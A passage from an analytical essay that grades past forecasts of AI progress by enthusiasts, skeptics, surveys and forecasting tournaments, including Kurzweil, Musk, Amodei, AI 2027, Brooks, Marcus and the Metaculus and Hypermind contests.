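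The finding that people don't time their predictions of AI's arrival to their own deaths still holds after the corrections. Of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, reports a practically zero correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

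The cleaned data also allow a rough test of whether people give different forecasts in public. Public statements gave dates about a decade earlier than similar people gave in surveys, although about half of the surveys showed no clear difference. For example, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and the median date for a machine that could do most human jobs was 2040. AI Impacts had expected a gap because people with exciting views are more likely to volunteer them. That would make public debate too optimistic even if nobody changed their forecast for an audience.

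### Kurzweil grades himself

The futurist Ray Kurzweil has made more forecasts with specific dates than almost anyone. He told Fortune (2017) that of 147 predictions he made in the late 1990s about 2009, 86% were correct, and 78% were correct to the year. The independent graders in *Assessing Kurzweil* judged only 42% true or weakly true and 46% false. Another 34 volunteers graded 105 of his predictions about 2019 and judged about half of them false and only about a quarter true or weakly true.

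Part of the gap comes from the way Kurzweil words his predictions. For 2019, he predicted that computers would be largely invisible and embedded in walls, tables, chairs, desks, clothing, jewelry and bodies. A lenient grader could call this roughly right because of smart watches, while a strict one would object that tables rarely contain computers. Kurzweil has a reason to be lenient because his reputation is at stake. But independent graders have a bias too, because they will usually mark a prediction false if they misunderstand it.

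A 42% success rate may also be good for ten-year forecasts about technology. Luu, who regraded several futurists, put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%, though by a different standard. In his clearest errors, Kurzweil expected technology to arrive too soon. The five predictions for 2019 that every volunteer called false were all about lifelike virtual contact, such as routine three-dimensional phone calls.

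### Hinton, Musk, Altman and Amodei

More recent forecasts have closer deadlines. In the table, a positive error means the forecast was too fast.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Unclear without an agreed test | Positive, by his own account |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Not yet, in December 2026 | At least +11 months |
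| Altman, January 2025: first AI agents may join the workforce | 2025 | Partly true, mainly in programming | Too vague to score |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | True at Anthropic by September 2026 | Up to +12 months at Anthropic |
| Schrittwieser, 2025: AI works alone for a full day | Mid-2026 | About 12 hours by March 2026 | About −3 months |

Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

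Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has repeatedly pushed back his predicted date for superhuman AI. In 2024 he guessed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In 2025 he said digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this latest forecast essentially the old prediction with a later date, and has offered to bet against both.

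The two versions of the forecast differ slightly because the new one excludes physical work. But over 29 months, the time left until Musk's date shrank only from about 21 months to 16. His forecasts erred in the direction that helps him raise money, and missing a date didn't make him more cautious. His record is the strongest evidence of hype among the company leaders here, but it isn't conclusive, because AI progress sped up in 2026 and someone with no company to promote could also have expected a lot by the end of 2027.

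Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more careful. He wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and change what companies produce, but "may" could mean a 20% chance or an 80% chance. His forecast was partly about use and economic effects, as well as capability. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), general assistants such as ChatGPT agent struggled to attract users in 2025, while the programming tool Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year by September.

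### Whose code did Amodei mean?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded this "false in the relevant sense". But in October 2026, Infobae reported that, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Whether Amodei was right depends on what "the code" covers:

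- If he meant code everywhere, the forecast failed. Figures from one AI company can't show whether it has come true since.
- If he meant code at Anthropic, the forecast was at most a year late. It may have been less, since the share could have passed 90% before September 2026.
- If he meant the work of programming, even the 2026 figure isn't enough, because Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude writes.

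Most listeners would probably have understood him to mean code in general, so that reading is the fairest. A company leader can easily make a broad claim and later defend a narrow one. If he meant only code at Anthropic, though, his forecast fits Todd's finding that what leaders said would take six months usually took six to 18.

Company forecasts can also be too cautious. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, predicted in 2025 that AI would work alone for eight hours by mid-2026. A model reached a 12-hour time horizon by March 2026, which suggests his forecast was slightly too cautious, though that figure assumes 50% reliability and has a wide margin of error. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis,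 which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to promise more than the very small discoveries it forecast. Its forecast is therefore good evidence that people with an interest in hype can underestimate AI through ordinary misjudgment. But the company may instead have wanted to sound responsible, or thought a modest promise would be easier to beat.

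### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed forecast that AI enthusiasts have published. It tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI agents are impressive but unreliable in mid-2025. By late 2025, the company has built an AI that is especially good at helping with AI research. Coding is fully automated in early 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year.

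Many readers of *AI 2027* thought its authors believed superintelligence would probably exist by 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because superintelligence might take decades longer than expected but can't arrive before the present. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and gives 2026 or earlier a 10% chance, they still think there is a 70% chance that superintelligence will come after 2027.

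In February 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantity they divided the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace, so a result below 1 means the forecast was too fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but the results varied widely:

- They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
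- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the date in the scenario.
- The 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace in their model, but at 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

The 65% figure comes from averaging the categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, mostly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The authors thought computing power deserved less weight and chose the lower figure as their headline, which counts in their favor. Their predictions also included enough numbers for readers to check them, which Simon's and Kurzweil's often didn't.

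If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Nine months later, they thought AI was speeding up AI progress sooner than the scenario had predicted. The METR estimate that led Lifland and colleagues to return to 2027 implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.7, which *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. The group's August 2026 model, run with its most aggressive settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In November, the group's members put the chance of having AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

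The speed-up is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and its figure for AI's share of the acceleration was a guess. A result about one company in one month also shouldn't outweigh a year of predictions on 15 measures. But if the estimate is roughly right, some of the best-known AI enthusiasts badly underestimated progress over three months. They had become more cautious during 2025 as results came more slowly than they expected, which a desire to promote early dates doesn't explain.

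### Bold forecasts that came true

In 2025 an AI system from Google DeepMind scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In late 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had given AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold by 2025, and the researcher Paul Christiano had given it 8%. Both thought it probably wouldn't happen, but people often credit Yudkowsky with predicting it because the two had disagreed about it publicly. At those odds, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85. Lower scores are better, so Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate, though both scores are poor.

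Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has a better claim to foresight. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. He correctly predicted $100 million training runs, broad export controls on AI chips, and systems that improve their answers by reasoning step by step. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander calls the account a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, so he is not a neutral judge, and Kokotajlo himself says he got many things wrong. But his correct predictions were specific, and few people were making them in 2021.

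### Why lists of failed predictions can't give an error rate

Lists of failed predictions are popular, but their compilers usually choose striking predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that only 20% of settled forecasts came true, but that is one forecast out of five, and the ledger sets out to record the "loudest" claims. Nobody knows how many quieter forecasts it left out, so we can't infer from the 20% how often enthusiasts are wrong. Taylor, whose collection also contains mostly overestimates, acknowledges that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

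Compilers also have to choose a test for each claim. The Ledger judged Hinton's forecast by the number of radiologists, not by how well software reads scans. A list that records only "missed" counts small and large errors the same. The AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so Taylor marked the forecast false. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came 11 months after the deadline, while Simon and Newell's chess forecast was off by 30 years.

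Lists of predicted dates for human-level AI have a worse problem. Until it arrives, the only settled predictions are those whose dates have passed, and all of them are wrong, however good the forecasters were. Short-range predictions are also overrepresented among them. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people predicted human-level AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years. By the end of 2010, 60 of the 90 predictions had failed. Half of those 60 were ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all 90.

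Armstrong and Sotala compared 15 failed predictions with the rest, found that the two groups looked alike, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same flaws. They overlooked that a prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so failed predictions should have shorter time spans than the whole set. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that if they don't, newer forecasters must have been choosing different time spans from older ones, which makes the resemblance evidence against Armstrong and Sotala's inference.

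Citing only the successes is just as misleading. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes early enthusiasts who bet their careers on AI becoming important. He thought this was a bad bet, but they were right. They include Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shaped Claude's personality. Matthews is right to learn from having dismissed them. But he remembers them partly because they succeeded, and a list of people who bet their careers on expert systems in the 1980s would include far fewer successes.

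Calculating an error rate requires a list of predictions fixed before the outcomes were known. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. The authors choose and grade their own predictions, and the tally doesn't show whether the wrong ones overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress.

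## The record of skeptics

Skeptics have disputed enthusiasts' predictions since the 1960s. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attacked Simon and Newell's predictions in a RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in 1972 expanded the attack into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*.

Dreyfus objected to the assumption that thinking consists of applying explicit rules to separate facts. He argued that people rely mostly on skill and on a sense of what matters in a situation, and that they can't fully write either down. More rules don't help, because people still need to know when each rule applies, and a second rule for that raises the same problem. For example, a rule that customers pay before leaving a shop doesn't cover a fire, and no list of exceptions is complete.

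Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of rule-based AI held up for decades. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s wrote large sets of rules for language and common sense, and their programs kept failing outside narrow subjects. Dreyfus was less accurate about what computers could achieve. He made fun of the chess programs of 1965 and lost to one in 1967, although he later said he had only been describing existing programs. Today's language models handle ambiguous sentences without hand-written rules, which supports his view of rules but contradicts the title of his book, *What Computers Can't Do*.

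The applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of automating specific tasks and of using computers to study the nervous system. But he thought research meant to connect the two, especially work on general-purpose robots, had achieved very little. His main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". If a chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, looking ten moves ahead means considering 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences. Lighthill thought programs avoided this only when people built in knowledge of the particular problem.

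Lighthill was right about the methods of his time, and 50 years after his report nobody was selling a robot that could do ordinary housework. But combinatorial explosion turned out to be less of an obstacle than he thought. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, and AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, learned which moves were worth considering. British funding for AI fell sharply after the report, so Lighthill's pessimism may have caused some of the slow progress that followed in Britain.

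### Hofstadter and LeCun

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong in 1997. He remained a skeptic long afterward and felt that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Then systems began to translate well, answer difficult questions and write poetry. The blog Planned Obsolescence quotes him as saying that the accelerating progress had "completely caught me off guard". Giving up a position he had held for decades probably hurt his pride, so his change of mind is good evidence that he was responding to the systems and not to an audience.

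Yann LeCun made an unusually specific claim in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. By early 2023, chatbots were correctly answering when asked what happens to the object. LeCun's prediction was wrong, though he could fairly reply that one correct answer to a famous question doesn't prove that a system understands physics.

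### Brooks's scorecards

Rodney Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), he observed that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to catch on after its first demonstration. He then gave dates for driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. In most cases, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. In others, he predicted that it would happen by a given year, or not in his lifetime.

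In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his 2018 predictions had held up "pretty well" but had been slightly too optimistic overall. He found this ironic, since many readers had thought him very pessimistic at the time. The table compares some of the predictions with the situation he described in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Situation by mid-2026 |
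|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in five cities in 2025, with ten planned for 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| A driverless taxi goes anywhere within an area of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo does this, with remote human help |
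| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023–2027 | Brooks counts large language models |

A "not before" prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date, so it comes true even if the event never happens. This makes Brooks's list a good check for excessive pessimism, although anyone can pass by choosing early enough dates. Some people did disagree with Brooks, and took offense in 2018 at his forecast for electric cars. But that forecast and several others are about how widely people will use a technology, so they provide little evidence of how well he predicts capability.

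His grading is lenient in places. Language models are a form of deep learning, so they aren't the "next big thing" beyond it that he predicted, though he admits he had no idea the breakthrough would be language models. He also graded seven predictions in mid-2026, before their dates had passed, but those grades seem likely to hold.

Driverless taxis are the hardest case. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but differ from what people promised. He puts Waymo there because staff can send its cars instructions remotely and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. The remote help matters in practice. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked junctions while waiting for a person to confirm what to do.

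For the 50-city forecast, Brooks decided to count services like Waymo's anyway, which made it easier to prove him wrong. If he applied the same standard to his forecast of a taxi that can go anywhere within an area, that forecast would be at least seven years too late, because Waymo was already operating in 2025. Whether he badly underestimated driverless cars therefore depends on how much human help a car can have and still count as "driverless", which he didn't specify in 2018.

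### Marcus's wall, predictions and bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of large language models. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that deep learning, in which networks learn patterns from large amounts of data, works best when rough answers are good enough and is unreliable in unusual situations. He also argued that larger networks were improving on benchmarks without gaining real comprehension. He wanted researchers to combine these networks with symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit rules and facts.

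ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and systems then improved quickly for years. But the article set no date or test, so it isn't a capability forecast, although its title suggests one. Marcus was right that systems would keep making things up. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, made the narrower claim that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. That was true, but it was compatible with fast progress because companies no longer relied only on scale. They also trained models by trial and error, gave them more time to reason and connected them to other software.

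Marcus also publishes predictions each year. In March 2024 he listed seven, including several models at the level of GPT-4, price wars, modest profits, no robust solution to hallucinations, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. At the end of the year he counted all seven as essentially correct. Most were, but his prediction of "no massive advance" is doubtful, because in December OpenAI's o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored about 2%. For 2025 he divided 25 predictions into high, medium and low confidence. This is better than giving no confidence levels, but calculating a Brier score requires probabilities.

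His most useful commitment is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries
- learn almost any new video game within hours
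- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-caliber books
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (20,000 / 22,000). The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. A panel of judges that both sides accept will decide the outcome. The panel can allow some tailoring of a system to a task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage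 left out physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

For Marcus to lose, AI must not only do the other seven tasks but also reach the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, which most people never do. He could therefore win in 2027 even if AI has become better than most people at almost everything on the list. Early forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him an 83% chance of winning, according to the site's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

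In September 2026, Marcus counted "approximately zero" of the tasks as solved. This is only one side's count, and the judges haven't ruled. His count looks too low for the last task. An amendment made that task easier, and a system now has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into a form a computer can check. Nobody seems to have run that test, but by September an OpenAI model had produced a computer-checked version of a 166-page proof.

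Marcus has also tried to bet against Musk. In 2022 Musk expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Wadhwa and Marcus proposed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022). AI would have to pass at least three for Musk to win. Other backers raised the pool to half a million dollars, but Musk didn't reply. In April 2024 Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Musk's forecast of superhuman AI by around the end of 2025. An investor then offered to raise this to $10 million, as Marcus recounted in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk ignored that offer and another in 2026.

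Marcus would have won the 2024 bet, and he deserves credit for proposing terms that could have cost him money. But a critic who chooses which claims to oppose can pick the most extreme ones, and betting against Musk's deadlines takes little foresight. If a breakthrough has a 20% chance of arriving each year, someone who always says "not this year" will be right 80% of the time but give no warning before it arrives.

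### Schmidt and the world-class mathematician

Marcus did worse when he disputed a more careful claim. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said on the podcast Moonshots (2025) that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. He argued that mathematics uses a more limited language than ordinary speech and doesn't require data from the physical world, so systems could keep practicing as long as they had electricity. Todd reports that Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy".

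AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that same month shocked mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), but Olympiad problems have known answers, so the result didn't prove that AI could do research. The evidence for that came in 2026:

- In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry.
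- In July, mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, which Roytburg (2026) covered in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.
- In September, people and AI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down.
- In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, notes that it retracted three and revised 14 within a day, which is about 2% of the papers.

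Schmidt was therefore right, or at most a few months early. He never defined "world-class", and in 2026 Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that models were producing stunning results but were still nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. That claim became much harder to defend after the October release. Marcus gave no probability, but "pure fantasy" implies one close to zero.

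Not all of Schmidt's other forecasts were as good. SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reports a 2025 prediction that failed, since most programmers still had their jobs a year later. His mathematics forecast was about what AI could do, while his programmer forecast also depended on what employers would do with it.

Many people without a reputation for skepticism made the same mistake as Marcus, so contrarianism may not explain it. Todd, for example, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, and AI researchers' median date was decades away. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt, who studied these systems closely, expected only "mildly interesting conjectures" to be resolved within a year. Ordinary misjudgment could explain why Marcus's forecast was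 much too low, but his dismissive wording is more suspicious, because the Olympiad results gave Schmidt at least some support.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

Marcus called the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing", but objected in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) to the idea that AI had done it alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician with expertise in AI, had guided the work for months. The proof ran to 250,000 pages and, as far as Marcus knew, introduced no new techniques. It also depended on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing like these, so Marcus doubted the success would carry over to those fields.

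This argument rests on evidence rather than contrarianism. Results are easier to check in mathematics than in most other fields, and Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods that can be checked would help most there. But Schmidt gave a similar reason for expecting rapid progress in mathematics. If Marcus already held this view in 2025, he had grounds to take Schmidt's forecast seriously.

Marcus's claim that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis without Alpöge is harder to support. Alpöge guided Claude, but that doesn't show what Claude would have managed with less help. Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, a special-purpose feat that led to little else. But Deep Blue was built to play chess, while Claude is a general system that used special-purpose tools, as a mathematician might. Claude is therefore more likely to be useful elsewhere, though the proof doesn't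 show how useful.

### Where skeptics were right

Skeptics have done best on questions that involve the physical world, employers or money. Brooks was right that household robots would progress slowly and that driverless taxis would be slow to spread to many cities. All four failed forecasts in the AI Forecast Ledger were too optimistic. Marcus pointed out in September 2026 that AI had barely affected the global economy, which fits Todd's findings.

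Skeptics did worst on text, programming and mathematics, where systems can practice easily and researchers can often check the answers. For the most part, they have been more accurate about the use and effects of AI than about its capability, and Brooks also thinks these move at different speeds. Skeptics go wrong when they see that the economy hasn't changed and conclude that the systems haven't improved much.

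Some objections to the mathematics results also change the subject from capability to usefulness. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's October results, but thought that critics who kept stressing this didn't understand how mathematical progress works. Usefulness matters to an investor, but it has no bearing on whether a forecaster was right that AI would solve the problems.

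### Replacing a test after AI passes it

People have long named things that only humans could do, then chosen new ones when machines did them. Wright (2026), in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, traces this from chess to Go to poetry. In September 2026, after the Navier–Stokes result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) of a "neverending shell game" in which critics say that of course AI can do the latest dramatic thing, deny ever doubting it, and ask to be woken when it does something else. Twenty years earlier, he wrote, even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. He included himself among those who had been wrong.

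Skeptics can fairly reply that a test may measure less than people thought. Hofstadter expected chess to require general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it doesn't. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" made a similar point about language in 2020. Models had already beaten people on several earlier tests but still understood language much less well, so the paper introduced MMLU, a harder benchmark of exam questions in many subjects.

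A new test is fair if the system that passed the old one still fails at the ability that test was supposed to indicate. Critics who can't point to such failures, and who object only because AI passed, are moving the goalposts. Critics who propose a new test should describe it before any system passes it and say how far a pass would change their forecast. Even if the new test is fair, their forecast about the old one still counts as wrong.

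By this rule, people were right to say that Deep Blue's win didn't show general intelligence, since the machine couldn't hold a conversation or even play checkers. Mathematicians were also right in July 2025 that Olympiad medals didn't prove research ability, because no system had yet solved important open problems. If a critic who made that argument then also said after October 2026 that solving hundreds of open problems didn't count, they would need to show what those systems still couldn't do in mathematics. Marcus and Brundage mostly avoided this problem by writing down their ten tasks three years ahead, though the judges still have to decide what "Nobel-caliber" means.

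Even a flawed test usually provides some evidence. Suppose a skeptic gives a system a 10% chance of having some general ability, and expects a system with the ability to pass a test 90% of the time and one without it to pass 30% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise the estimate to 25%. If the skeptic then learns that the test was easier than it looked, and that systems without the ability pass 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the estimate to about 14%. Returning to 10% would be justified only if systems without the ability passed as often as systems with it.

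## Tournaments, expert panels and surveys with known outcomes

Musk set his own deadlines, and Marcus chose which claims to bet against. In a tournament or survey, the organizers choose the questions and everyone answers the same ones, so nobody can build a good record by picking easy questions. Most participants also have less of an audience to please than a founder or columnist. If their forecasts are still biased in one direction, concern for reputation is probably not the only cause.

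### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts emailed leading AI researchers, and 352 of them gave dates for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged them "just right". The median date was too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had been nearly certain it would do by 2023. Their date for the history essay, 2023, matched Alexander's. According to Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, while language and programming progressed faster.

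Alexander could grade the forecasts only against what had happened by 2023. The researchers had predicted that AI would prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, but an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. If that result counts, the forecast was 40 years too late, a far larger error than any Alexander had to consider.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and about 740 researchers, most of them new. This time nine milestones arrived before the median date and none arrived on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Three had already happened when the researchers answered. An AI had beaten poker champions in 2019, for example, but the median date for that was 2027.

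Respondents may have misread questions about things AI could already do because they assumed a survey wouldn't ask about them. Alexander checked this using ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. Judges ruled that it met five more of the milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had no model of progress and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. They would say "about six years" for a moderately hard-sounding milestone in 2016, and say the same in 2022. The typical median date moved three years between the surveys, whereas it would have moved six if respondents had kept giving the same number of years and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. On his account, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky, because language models happened to improve at the end of the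 period they chose.

Alexander also suggests that people choose a number that sounds supportive of the field but not starry-eyed. That would be a mild form of adjusting a forecast to suit an audience, even in a survey. But people who have never thought about a question will also choose a round number, and there is no way to tell the two apart from the surveys. Researchers did respond to events, and Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. They also warn that AI optimists may be more likely to answer such surveys, which makes the slow forecasts of 2022 more striking.

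### Two early contests

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Each forecast was a range of values with probabilities attached, so Prieto checked where in the range the outcome fell. If a crowd is unbiased, outcomes should fall in the top half of its range as often as in the bottom half.

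Taken together, the 69 questions showed no bias. They did when Prieto split them by subject:

- The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks.
- It overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.
- It slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain this.

A single average for "AI progress" can mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel out, as they did here. The crowd's overestimates of the speed of progress were also large. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the forecast range than between the 10th and 50th percentiles. With a calibrated crowd, outcomes between the 10th and 50th percentiles would be four times as common as those below the 10th.

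Prieto doubted that all the questions measured AI progress. Some computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The overestimates are therefore weaker evidence of hype than they look.

The crowd did poorly overall. Its logarithmic score averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this kind on the site. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely would score zero. The AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort. Metaculus replied to similar criticism by analyzing all of its resolved AI questions, and found that its combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. An earlier analysis, from July 2021, had found weak and inconclusive signs that the site's forecasters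 expected AI to progress too fast, so forecasters may not always underestimate AI.

The second contest dealt only with benchmarks and other measures of capability. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predict scores for June 2022. The benchmarks included MMLU, the set of exam questions mentioned earlier, and MATH, a set of high school competition problems on which computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. According to Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected 57% on MMLU, up from 44%, and the best system scored 68%. On MATH they expected about 13%, up from 7%, and thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best system scored 50%.

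The superforecasters greatly underestimated progress on both benchmarks, especially MATH. Their forecasts were too low by 37 percentage points on MATH and 11 on MMLU. Log-odds give a fairer comparison because they allow for the S-shaped curve. In log-odds, the actual gain was 3.8 times the predicted gain on MATH and 1.9 times on MMLU.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, while believing that most colleagues were more cautious still. A year later, Steinhardt published new forecasts for July 2023. The outcome fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, near the middle of both ranges. Steinhardt, who had written down numerical forecasts and checked them, had largely corrected the earlier error within a year. It helped that the new forecasts came after the jump in scores, when the pace of progress was already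 clear.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The 169 participants argued in teams about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025.

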